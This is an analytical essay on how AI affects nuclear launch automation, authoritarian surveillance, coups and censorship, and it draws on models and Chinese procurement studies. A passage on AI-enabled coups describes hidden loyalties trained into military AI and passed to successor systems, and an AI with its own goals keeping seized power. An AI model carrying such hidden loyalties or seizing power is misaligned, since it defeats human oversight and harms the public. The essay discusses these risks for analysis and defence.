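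Verification is the weakest part of these proposals. Inspectors can count missiles in satellite images, but they can't see whether a person or a program approves a launch. To prove that a person does, a government would have to open its most secret networks to a rival, which could use what it learned to attack them. Even then, engineers could show inspectors one version of the software and install another the next day. A physical safeguard, such as a switch that a person has to turn by hand, might be easier to demonstrate, but inspectors would still need to confirm that no circuit bypasses it.

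An unverified promise can still be useful if a state has its own reasons to keep it. Most leaders don't want a machine to start a nuclear war for them, so a ban on automated launch would require little of them and change little. Perry World House notes that governments find it easy to disavow such a machine but have made no formal commitment to renounce it. A limit on AI's role in warning or planning would matter more, but a state that expected to gain minutes by breaking it would have a stronger motive to cheat.

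### The argument over an American Dead Hand

In 2019, the American defence scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needed a Dead Hand of its own. They feared that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons would leave a president too little time to respond. An AI-based system would detect an attack, select a response the president had approved in advance and direct the forces. Killing the president or cutting communications would then no longer prevent retaliation.

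The proposal would help most if American retaliation were in doubt. But submarines at sea would survive an attack that destroyed Washington, and before attacking, an enemy would have to be nearly certain that no launch order could reach them. The United States has also protected the order without automating the decision. From 1961 to 1990, it kept a command post called Looking Glass in the air around the clock, with a general on board who could pass on launch orders if the command centres on the ground were destroyed. Reviving continuous flights would be expensive, but crews can question a warning and a president can change their instructions.

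The trigger matters as much as the degree of automation. If the system acted on warning, a false alarm like those of 1979 or 1983 could start a war before anyone had time to check it. If it acted only after nuclear explosions, as Perimeter was designed to, it would avoid that danger but would not prevent missiles from being destroyed in their silos. It could still mistake a limited strike for an attempt to destroy the country, and retaliate when the surviving leaders wanted to negotiate. Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre and a strong supporter of military AI, said in 2019 that nuclear command was the one area where he would hold back from using it.

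The surveys by Schwartz and Horowitz offer only weak evidence that politicians would give in to automated threats, though supporters could point to the extra fear such threats might cause. A real exchange was less encouraging for them. On 31 July 2025, the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand during an online quarrel with Donald Trump. The next day, Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer to Russia.

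## Theory: how AI changes a ruler's hold on power

Soviet leaders kept officers in the Dead Hand system who could refuse to launch, but a ruler facing a revolt usually wants fewer people to be able to refuse orders. On 9 October 1989, East German security forces let about 70,000 demonstrators march through Leipzig, and the party leader lost power nine days later. AI could help a ruler in that position find the organisers before the march or replace the soldiers who might not shoot.

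### The entrenchment argument

The argument that AI entrenches rulers starts with the cost of surveillance. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, needed people to read letters and listen to calls. The Washington think tank CNAS (2020) pointed out that a regime doesn't have to pay a program to read text messages or follow someone's movements, so it can watch more people with far fewer resources.

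Cheap surveillance helps police find organisers early, which matters because protests grow by imitation. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot alone, another will join after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts and eventually everyone joins. But if police remove the person who was waiting for one rioter, the riot ends with a single rioter. Real crowds have several people waiting for each number of rioters, so police would have to remove more people, though still only a small part of the crowd.

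Surveillance also raises each citizen's expected penalty for joining a protest. Suppose police identify 5% of protesters and punish them with the loss of two years' pay. The expected penalty is then a tenth of a year's pay. If cameras raise the share identified to 50%, it rises to a full year's pay. The ruler could instead cut the punishment to about ten weeks' pay and deter people as well as before. This would help explain why governments might rely less on violence as their information improves.

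The last step is to replace the people who carry out repression. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an essay in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, describes uncrewed vehicles as "cheap, effective, and loyal weapons against protestors". It also argues that AI could shrink the middle class, which has often pressed for democracy, and leave governments as independent of their citizens as some oil states are. This second argument is more speculative because it depends on how much work AI takes over and who receives the profits, and many newly unemployed graduates might instead threaten a ruler.

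A ruler's opponents can use AI too. Feldstein, who described early AI repression in 2019, writes in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) that AI gives autocrats scale, speed and efficiency but also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. Listing each side's advantages can't show which side gains more, because each adapts to the other.

### A model with two sides

Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, built a formal model in which the same technology helps both the government and its opponents. The government chooses how much effort, r, to put into preemptive repression. An opposition group chooses how much effort, p, to put into organising. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. S(r) is the chance that the government stops the group before it can organise, and G(p) is the chance that the group brings down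 the government if it does organise. So

chance of downfall = (1 − S(r)) × G(p)

Effort is a burden for both sides, and better digital technology, t, makes extra effort less burdensome. A government represses more when it expects a more active opposition, but the opposition tries less when it expects more repression, because its effort is then more likely to fail. Better technology therefore always increases repression, both because repression becomes easier and because the opposition becomes more dangerous, but it can either increase or decrease the opposition's effort.

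Dragu and Lupu work through a simple case in which S(r) = r, G(p) = p, and each side's cost is its effort squared divided by 2t. Each side increases its effort until a little more effort would cost as much as it gained, which gives r = t × p for the government and p = t × (1 − r) for the opposition. Solving the two equations gives r = t²/(1 + t²) and p = t/(1 + t²).

| Technology level (t) | Government stops the group early | Group wins if it organises | Government falls |
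|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 4 | 94% | 24% | 1% |

Early advances in technology make the government less secure, and later ones make it much more secure. The government's chance of downfall peaks when t is about 0.58. Dragu and Lupu describe this peak as the point beyond which repression makes the opposition try less, but in their example the opposition keeps trying harder until t reaches 1. Between 0.58 and 1, the government becomes safer only because repression grows faster than resistance.

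In the table, groups that manage to organise win 24% of the time both when t is 0.25 and when t is 4, yet the ruler's chance of downfall drops from 22% to about 1%. A researcher who studied only organised movements would conclude that technology had made no difference, because the sample would exclude movements that could have resembled Poland's Solidarity but never started. Similarly, shootings of protesters may decline only because fewer people reach the street.

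Even technology that helps only the opposition leads to more repression. If t rises from 1 to 4 for the opposition alone, the chance of downfall drops from 25% to 16%. The government is still worse off, because it spends more than twice as much on repression, so it would rather ban the technology. Dragu and Lupu infer that governments able to admit some technologies and block others, such as China's and Russia's, are more likely to stay in power. Their example doesn't quite support this. If t rises to 4 for the government alone, the chance of downfall is 4%, compared with about 1% when both sides get the technology. Blocking the opposition's tools lets the government spend less to stay in power, but it then eases repression a little.

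Nobody knows where any real country stands on this scale, and t covers phones and the internet as well as AI. The model also leaves out innocent citizens, so more repression never creates new enemies. Because it leaves out police officers and soldiers too, the government's orders are carried out automatically.

### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, focus on innocent citizens who are wrongly flagged as threats. Any program that scores people by risk needs a threshold above which police investigate. With a low threshold, police catch more real opponents but also more harmless people, whose families may turn against the regime. Raising the threshold reduces these mistakes but misses more real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the autocrat's "calibration dilemma".

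Their example is a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If "99% accurate" means that it flags 99% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag about ten real threats and about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct. The same base-rate problem makes peacetime missile alarms unreliable.

Police can improve on this result in several ways. The table assumes that each signal, such as phone records or purchases, is 99% accurate unless stated otherwise, and that police act only when every signal they use points to the same person.

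| Method | Threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, everyone scanned | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two independent signals | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Three independent signals | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| One signal with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| One signal, used only on 1,000 suspects who include five of the threats | 5 | 10 | 33% |

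Combining three signals solves the problem only if they fail for unrelated reasons. An innocent courier who meets strangers, travels at odd hours and changes phones often could look suspicious on all three. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people wrongly flagged by the first signal are like this, about 1,000 innocent people will still be flagged after the third, and only 1% of the flags will be right. Starting from known suspects is more dependable, and Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for this, but police then never look at the other five threats, who weren't on the list.

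Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they write of rare events that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic." The rarer dissidents are, the lower the false-alarm rate has to be for flags to be useful, but their rarity doesn't prevent better AI from reaching that rate. Some trade-off will remain as long as the system makes any errors, but it could become too small for a ruler to care about.

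They have better reasons to doubt that AI will get that far. Citizens who learn what the system looks for change their behaviour, by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, so last year's data predict less well. Local officials misreport trouble, hiding it when their superiors reward calm and inventing it when they reward vigilance. And some future protesters will march because of events that haven't happened yet, so no program can find their decision in today's messages.

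The effect of wrongly flagging people depends on what the police do with the list. If an officer needs two hours to check each file, 10,000 files take 20,000 hours, or about ten officers working for a year. A city of a million people could staff this, and a language model could do much of the first reading. If the police instead arrest everyone on the list, the policy backfires when more than one in a thousand wrongful arrests creates a determined opponent, because the new opponents then outnumber the ten threats removed. At a rate of one in a hundred, the arrests would create about 100 opponents.

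Anastasopoulos and Lian expect rulers who face this choice to swing between tightening control and abruptly loosening it, a cycle they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's Covid health codes, which kept some harmless people at home and which local officials in Henan reportedly used to stop bank depositors from protesting. The dilemma changes in a period of mass anger. If 10,000 of the million people are ready to protest, half of the people flagged are real opponents even with a single signal, but there are far too many opponents to arrest quietly.

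Poor surveillance can still frighten people who think it works. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates would never know whether a guard was watching. The bluff lets a regime deter more people than it can monitor, but it may fail suddenly, because each person who gets away with defiance shows others that the system has gaps. The entrenchment argument also includes this kind of fear, but as a lasting gain.

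### Data from frightened people

Another objection is that harsher repression leaves a regime's AI less to learn from, because frightened people hide their views from the software as well as from the ruler. Research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" and reports that an experiment with Chinese censorship data supports it. More data wouldn't easily fix this if it all came from people hiding their real views.

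This objection applies most to software that infers opinions. A camera that matches faces to identity photographs doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. A regime might also learn from people abroad who speak more freely. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), an article in the Journal of Democracy, argues that autocracies have an advantage because they can collect valuable data from democracies, while democracies take in data distorted by repression.

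### The last-mile argument

Even perfect surveillance can only identify people. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem* that a regime still relies on coercion for enforcement, and that the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey.

Suppose AI raises the share of protesters whom police can identify from 10% to 80%. If officers act on 90% of the names, a protester's chance of punishment rises from 9% to 72%. But if officers lose faith in the regime and act on only 10%, the chance is 8%, slightly lower than before AI. Officers also tend to change sides together, since each is safer refusing an order when others refuse it. A ruler may therefore have excellent control for years and lose most of it within days. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that Iran's rulers survived the uprising of January 2026 through extreme violence, after AI cameras had failed to keep people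 off the streets.

Rulers can also use AI to monitor the people who enforce their rule. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky discusses an article he wrote with the security technologist Bruce Schneier. He argues that dictators have usually had to choose between loyal subordinates and capable ones, because a general good enough to win wars is also good enough to lead a coup. He says AI could help dictators avoid this choice by monitoring subordinates more closely or replacing them.

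Monitoring officials already works to some extent. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, which suggests that officials who are easy to punish individually can still resist as a group. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, thinks such resistance is becoming harder. Civil servants have been able to resist abuses of power partly because politicians couldn't see everything they did or thought, and AI can now merge records once kept in separate systems. She argues that this also threatens democracies, since an elected leader could use the merged records to find and punish officials who refuse an improper order.

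Replacing staff with AI would be a more complete answer to disloyalty. Margarita Simonyan, who heads the Russian broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters don't exist and can't be arrested. AI presenters also can't interrupt the news with an anti-war sign, as the Russian television journalist Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022. In 2025, a Russian minister said that AI could replace half of the country's officials. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are plans and boasts, and neither government has shown that it can run tax offices or police stations this way.

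Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Autonomous weapons would remove this refusal, which is the one that matters most in a revolt. They would be less useful for other police work involved in repression, such as searching homes, questioning suspects and guarding prisons. Drones can disperse a march, but a general strike can bring down a government even if the streets are empty. The threat of drones could still keep many people from joining a march or a strike.

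Gunitsky's main objection is that engineers have to maintain the machines. He calls them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and later sold the throne. They could delay an alert by a few hours or make a recognition system fail when it suited them, and the ruler wouldn't have the technical knowledge to notice. A ruler who could survive the desertion of a thousand soldiers out of 100,000 might not survive the disloyalty of one engineer out of 20. But it is much easier to watch 20 people, pay them extravagantly and hold their families hostage. Russia used rewards after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, exempting technology workers from conscription and subsidising their mortgages.

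Many autocracies will have to rent their most advanced AI from abroad, which makes them dependent on foreign companies and governments. In June 2026, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut both off for everyone until the end of the month. A regime that used one of them to run its police would have lost it without warning. Regimes can avoid this risk by running downloadable models on their own computers, though these are somewhat less capable. If AI systems learn to maintain themselves, rulers will depend less on engineers and more on the AI itself.

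### AI-enabled coups

The same technology could help someone seize power. In a 2025 report published by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, and that AI could remove that need. If a plot needs 20 commanders and each is 90% likely to go along, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 do is about 12%. If AI reduces the number needed to five, the chance rises to about 59%. A smaller plot is also less likely to leak.

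They describe three ways in which this could happen:

- A head of state or company could build AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Military AI might, for example, follow the leader's orders even when they are illegal.
- Someone inside a developer could train a hidden loyalty into a system that the armed forces later buy. If AI systems then designed their successors, they might pass the loyalty on.
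- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far ahead of everyone else's, and use it to plan the seizure, develop weapons or break into military networks.

These dangers apply to established democracies as well as dictatorships, because soldiers who won't fire on fellow citizens protect both. Davidson and colleagues propose that developers build AI to refuse to help with a coup, that independent auditors check it for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the most capable systems. An AI that reliably refused illegal orders could be a stronger safeguard than human soldiers, whom a plotter can bribe or threaten. Whether AI makes coups easier therefore depends partly on choices developers and governments make before anyone attempts one.

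The argument holds only if AI can do most of the work of the people it replaces, including controlling physical force. Ukraine's experience suggests this is still some way off, since its attack drones mostly depend on a human pilot to choose the target. Armed forces could also buy AI from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI wouldn't spread to every unit. A plotter who used AI to seize power would have to remove the people who could check it, and an AI with goals of its own could then keep the power for itself.

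AI could strengthen or weaken a sitting ruler's hold on power. Machines that obey the ruler would protect against generals, who have historically removed more dictators than popular uprisings have. But whoever controls the machines' software updates could take control of the whole coercive apparatus.

### Predictions that would separate the theories

The theories make different predictions about what should happen as AI surveillance spreads.

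| Outcome | AI entrenches rulers | Calibration dilemma | Last-mile argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | Fewer | Long quiet periods, then sudden large protests | Fewer in normal times, but still dangerous if police waver |
| Police | Fewer needed | More needed, to check flags | As many as before, until machines can replace them |
| Coups | Fewer | No clear prediction | No fewer, with a bigger role for technical staff |
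| Wrongful arrests | Fewer for each real opponent caught | More | Depends on how officers use the flags |
| Length of a regime's rule | Longer | Little change | Little change while rulers depend on people |

A fall in protests is the weakest test, because all three theories are compatible with it in normal times. The size and timing of protests would be a better test. If AI stops movements from forming, both large and small protests should become rarer. If it mostly frightens people into hiding their views, small protests should decline while occasional huge ones take the government by surprise. A continued flow of small protests would count against both. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, point out that the most digitally surveilled population in the world still protests.

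Police numbers are a better test of the entrenchment argument. If software replaces people who do surveillance, a regime should be able to keep the same level of control with fewer police. If the software produces long lists of doubtful names, or if arrests still need people, police forces should stay the same size or grow. A government might also keep officers it doesn't need because dismissed policemen are dangerous, so stable numbers alone wouldn't refute the argument.

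Wrongful arrests would be the most direct evidence about calibration, but governments hide them, and a court that convicts nearly everyone makes nearly every arrest look correct. Exiles, leaked files and the records of fallen regimes can reveal some wrongful arrests years later. A researcher would also need to know how many real opponents the police caught, because a larger police operation can arrest more innocent people even as its flags become more accurate.

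Changes in how long regimes last will take time to detect. Suppose there are 60 autocracies and 5% of them fall each year without AI. If AI halved the rate, one or two would fall in an average year instead of three, a difference that chance could easily produce. Over ten years, about 13 would fall instead of 24, which would be much easier to detect. Researchers would also have to sort the falls by cause, because a ruler whose cameras keep crowds off the streets may still lose power to a general or an engineer.

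## Statistical studies of AI surveillance and protest

Most of the statistical evidence on whether AI surveillance reduces protest comes from China, where local governments buy a lot of the technology and leave records of what they buy. In the founding study, *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues took 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. They also searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, and found 28,023 by police and other public security agencies.

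These agencies bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, or roughly 18 incidents, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, or 0.7 contracts. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits went into desk jobs. The drop in hiring supports the theory that AI entrenches rulers, which predicts that they will need fewer police, but the finding covers only new hiring, not the total size of the force.

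### Weather as an outside push

Comparing cities that have a lot of police AI with cities that have little would give the wrong answer. Police buy AI where there is trouble, and trouble in one quarter tends to continue into the next, so AI could appear to cause protests even if it prevented some. Beraja and colleagues needed something that changes the chance of unrest but doesn't depend on what the police own. They used the weather, since a thunderstorm can keep a crowd at home. The test had three steps:

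1. An algorithm searched 18 weather measures, such as rain, wind and visibility, for combinations that predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day.
2. The researchers added up the predicted unrest for each prefecture and quarter, to measure how favourable conditions were to protest.
3. They checked whether favourable conditions produced less unrest where the police had already bought more facial recognition.

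In prefectures with an average stock of police AI, a rise of one standard deviation in favourable conditions increased unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, the increase was 0.69 standard deviations. The table compares this result with other versions of the test.

| What the prefecture had one standard deviation more of | Effect of favourable conditions at the average | Change in that effect (standard error) | Share of the effect removed |
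|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 0.92 | −0.23 (0.12) | 25% |
| Police facial recognition combined with cameras | 0.91 | −0.57 (0.23) | 62% |
| AI bought by other agencies | 0.94 | −0.04 (0.03) | 5% |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | 0.98 | −0.01 (0.02) | 1% |

The row for other agencies is a placebo test, because AI in public banks, hospitals and schools is not meant to catch protesters. If it had seemed to reduce unrest as much as police AI did, the reason would probably have been that well-run places buy more technology and also have fewer protests. The effect of other agencies' AI was small and not statistically significant, which counts against that explanation.

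The placebo test is less decisive than it looks, however. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the gap between the police and non-police effects is about 1.5 times its standard error, and researchers usually want about 2. The main result is also borderline, though somewhat clearer with more controls. Police who buy AI may also get tougher in other ways, for example by recruiting informers. Beraja and colleagues found much the same effect after allowing for police hiring, but they couldn't measure everything the police did.

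The weather also didn't strongly predict unrest on its own. It did so only in combination with unrest elsewhere on the same day, so part of the predicted variation came from national waves of discontent, which are less random than a storm. The researchers also used the weather to check that unrest causes AI purchases, and reported effects of 0.35 to 0.38. When they reran the main version with 100 different random starting points for the algorithm, the median was 0.24, much closer to the 0.2 from the simple comparison. Dizikes (2023), in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, quotes Beraja as saying that the evidence "suggests that the technology is effective in chilling unrest". That is a fair description if "suggests" is taken to mean that the evidence points to an effect without proving it.

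### Firms that gain from repression

Police contracts give AI firms data as well as money. In 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people. A firm that uses such data to improve its software can build the improvements into products for shops and offices.

To measure this benefit, Beraja and colleagues studied firms whose first contract came from a security agency in a prefecture where unrest had recently been above the median. Within two years, these firms produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. The firms had not been growing unusually fast beforehand, so the police probably weren't just choosing firms that would have done well anyway.

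The researchers also estimate that the firms became about three times as likely to start exporting, but this result is weaker. The estimated increase is 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points, yet only 1% of the firms with such contracts exported at all between 2014 and 2021. The estimate can exceed that share because the calculation gives more weight to firms with many subsidiaries, so a few large companies probably account for most of the increase.

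These findings suggest a loop in which unrest leads the police to buy AI, their contracts help the firms innovate, and better AI helps the police prevent unrest. Beraja and colleagues call the result an "AI-tocracy", in which repression and innovation sustain each other. They didn't test whether the software that resulted from these contracts prevented protest better than earlier software. The loop could also slow down, because police who face less unrest have less reason to buy more AI.

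Beraja and colleagues don't argue that AI is the main reason for China's stability, or that repression is the main reason for its progress in AI. They add that the risk of the state seizing successful companies could outweigh the benefits of government contracts. Because they studied only facial-recognition firms, they can't say whether the contracts drew talent and money away from other research.

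### Cameras, algorithms and patrols

More recent work separates cameras from the software that analyses their pictures. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, uses image recognition to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street photographs taken at 577,637 places in China. It compares the cameras' locations with those of 136,330 protests and with each city's purchases of facial recognition.

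Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were densest. The number of cameras alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. Cameras reduced protests in the most heavily watched places, but only within about 200 metres, and some protests appeared to move 200 to 400 metres away. Such moves would reduce protests near the cameras without changing the city's total. The researchers conclude that visible cameras make people careful about where they protest, whereas facial recognition lets police identify organisers and stop them in advance.

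*AI-tocracy* also found that cameras alone did not reduce unrest and that combining them with facial recognition had the largest effect. But only an abstract of the newer paper seems to be public, and it gives no effect sizes and mentions no outside source of variation, such as the weather. Police tend to buy AI after unrest, but this can't easily explain the newer paper's main result, since it would link AI to more protests. However, cities that buy facial recognition may also repress protest in other ways, which could help explain the result.

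Finding cameras in photographs is a reasonably well-tested method. Goel (2021) reports a similar count from 1.6 million images of 16 large cities. People checked every camera the software found, and the estimates allowed for those it missed. But a photograph can't show whether a camera is switched on or connected to anything.

People still do much of the work of preventing protests. Guo (2024), in *Under Watchful Eyes*, found that cameras and human agents are both associated with fewer protests in China, but that only human agents make a citizen's complaint less likely to grow into unrest. The agents patrol neighbourhoods in red armbands or vests, visit people the government considers a threat, and try to settle disputes. In many neighbourhoods, they start each month with ten points and lose two to five if a complaint turns into collective action, which can reduce their pay.

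Local governments also use digital tools to watch these agents. Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes research by the sociologist Han Zhang, who used 51,611 procurement contracts to study "grid workers", the agents who monitor households and mediate conflicts. Some cities track their phones and make them upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Protests fell significantly in cities that adopted such monitoring. This supports the last-mile argument's claim that surveillance needs people to act on it, but weakens its claim that those people can easily shirk, at least in ordinary times. The contracts can't show whether the monitoring would keep them working in a mass uprising.

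### Unreported protests and unused equipment

News reports miss most Chinese protests. Zhang and Pan (2019), in *CASM*, used AI to search social media posts and found more than 100,000 collective protests and similar events between 2010 and 2017, an average of at least 12,500 a year. The news database used in *AI-tocracy* contains about 1,300 incidents a year, and only about a quarter of those are protests. The rest are demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott.

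Missing events do little to distort comparisons if they are missing at the same rate everywhere, but the rate may depend on the police. Suppose two prefectures each have 100 protests, and news outlets would normally report 20 in each. If the police in the second have more AI and also keep five of those stories out of the news, its count is 25% lower even though they prevented no protests. This difference is as large as the main effect in *AI-tocracy*. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors would probably treat differently. Censorship is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it could explain part of it. Counts from social media have a similar problem because censors delete posts.

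Purchases are also only a rough measure of use. The online magazine ChinaFile analysed some 76,000 procurement notices and judged that coordination of China's cameras and other surveillance technology was "partial at best". If much of the equipment sits unused, the studies may underestimate how effective a working system would be. They also can't distinguish better policing from a successful panopticon bluff.

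Carrozza and colleagues point out that the China Dissent Monitor, which tracks protests, has recorded more incidents even as digital surveillance has deepened. This rise is compatible with the finding that AI reduces protest, although the two seem to conflict. If unpaid wages and land seizures doubled the number of protests people wanted to hold, and AI prevented a quarter of them, the count would still rise by half. Unless the Monitor has become better at finding incidents, the rise shows that AI has not reduced protest enough to offset whatever else is driving people to protest.

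### Exports and regime survival

Other governments can buy the same technology. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected data on 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, mostly from company websites and news reports, so secret sales are missing. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 deals with China and 0.8 with the United States, while the average mature democracy made 1.6 with China and 2.4 with the United States.

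Wealth or distance could explain part of that difference, so the researchers controlled for both and used China's exports of other advanced technologies as a comparison. After these adjustments, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. None of its other advanced exports showed this pattern, and Chinese foreign aid didn't explain it.

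The timing of purchases suggests that governments buy surveillance AI for political reasons. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation higher, the country was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI that year. Imports had not been rising before the unrest, and mature democracies did not show this pattern. Chinese prefectures also bought facial recognition after unrest. The evidence that governments buy this technology in response to unrest is therefore stronger than the evidence that it works.

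The quality of elections tended to decline in autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest, but not in mature democracies. The researchers don't treat the imports as the cause. They think the imports and the decline may both result from a ruler's decision to tighten control, and imports of Chinese arms also rose with unrest. The decline was similar when autocracies and weak democracies imported American surveillance AI, though that estimate was less certain. The supplier may therefore matter less than the buyer's intentions.

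The same study offers a small piece of evidence on regime survival. Only one of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported more than the median amount of Chinese AI in periods of high unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five. The comparison also leaves out cases in which one autocrat replaced another, so it does not show whether AI helps individual autocrats stay in power.

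### Digital repression across countries

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) examines dictatorships between 2001 and 2017 using an index of digital repression. The index combines expert ratings of six practices, including social media monitoring, internet filtering and internet shutdowns. It doesn't cover facial recognition, so the findings apply to AI only indirectly.

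| Outcome when the index rises by one unit | Estimated change | Usual level |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one protest in a year | 4–6 percentage points lower | 58% |
| Chance that the regime collapses, comparing different regimes | about 1.3 points lower | 3.7% |
| Chance that the regime collapses, following the same regime over time | close to zero, not significant | 3.7% |

One unit is slightly more than the typical spread between regimes. The two results on collapse differ because regimes that control the internet tightly may last longer for other reasons, such as a strong ruling party. Comparing each regime with itself over time removes such fixed differences, and the apparent benefit then disappears. The comparison between regimes also lost statistical significance when the researchers used other methods. But only 41 regimes collapsed in those years, too few to detect a modest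 effect.

A reduction in protests should do more to help dictators survive now than in the past. Frantz and colleagues calculate that protests brought down 23% of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017, while coups brought down 9%. Before 2001, coups had accounted for about a third and protests for 16%. If digital repression greatly reduced protests, regimes should eventually last longer. But lowering the chance of a protest by a few percentage points may do little to stop the rare one that topples a government.

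Frantz and colleagues found that increases in digital repression went with more torture and political killing, probably because governments had better information about whom to attack. They cite research on Syria in which violence was more targeted where the government could monitor the internet and more indiscriminate where it couldn't. *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a review of research on digital dictatorship, cites a 2020 study by Xu Xu that also links digital surveillance to more targeted repression. These findings suggest that better information doesn't make rulers less violent, though fewer of their victims may be bystanders.

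A government's past behavior may also matter more than its technology. *When Do Authoritarian Regimes Use Digital Technologies for Covert Repression?* (2025) compares autocracies and finds that the spread of digital technology leads to more covert repression when combined with a history of open repression. It also identifies two routes to high covert repression that don't depend on digital technology. *Digital Authoritarianism* (Lucaccini, 2025) finds that democracies generally make little use of their capacity for digital repression, but those with illiberal leaders behave much like autocracies.

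The main datasets end before language models came into wide use: the Chinese contracts in 2019, the export deals in 2021 and the cross-country index in 2017. Facial recognition mostly helps police identify someone a camera has already seen. A language model could read millions of messages and flag a planned protest before it starts, or it could produce more false alarms than the police can handle. Researchers could test this by repeating the weather study with contracts for language-model systems, if Chinese local governments keep publishing what they buy.

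## Experiments and audits on censorship, propaganda and persuasion

Police who use a language model to read messages can find only what people are willing to write. Governments also try to control what people can read and what they believe. Evidence on how much AI helps them comes from tests of censorship software, audits of chatbots, trials of persuasion, and experiments on how Chinese citizens respond to being watched.

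### Training a censor on censored text

Censorship software on social media is often a classifier, a program that learns from posts labelled acceptable or sensitive and then scores new ones. It learns little about subjects nobody dares to mention. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, by the political scientist Eddie Yang, tests how much this matters in China.

*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes an experiment in which Yang scored ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, with a political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. He found that AI censors less accurately the more censorship and repression there has already been. Accuracy fell most in political crises, when people say things they had kept to themselves. Adding more censored posts to the training data hardly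 helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which Chinese censors don't control, improved accuracy significantly.

The weakness in a crisis is the most serious one for a ruler, because censorship software then catches a smaller share of sensitive posts just as their number grows. Suppose it catches 95% of 10,000 sensitive posts on an ordinary day and misses 500. If a crisis brings 100,000 such posts and the software catches only 80%, it misses 20,000, or 40 times as many.

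In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, the Hong Kong activist and former legislator Nathan Law (2026) describes similar limits to the software. Platforms use AI for a first scan, and human reviewers decide the unclear cases. Law doubts that foreign posts can make up for the missing data, because people inside China write in puns and code words that rarely appear on Western platforms. His view is compatible with Yang's result if foreign text closes only part of the gap.

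Law also describes how quickly censors can act. In September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. A user of the messaging app WeChat reported that his joke about immortality vanished from his phone and never reached his colleague. Few people would have called "immortality" a sensitive word a day earlier, but officials can add a word to a blocklist by hand, without any training data. A censor can therefore manage with a mediocre classifier as long as people supply the words to look for. Blocklists work less well against the blank sheets of paper that Chinese protesters held up against Covid restrictions, because the sheets had no slogan to ban.

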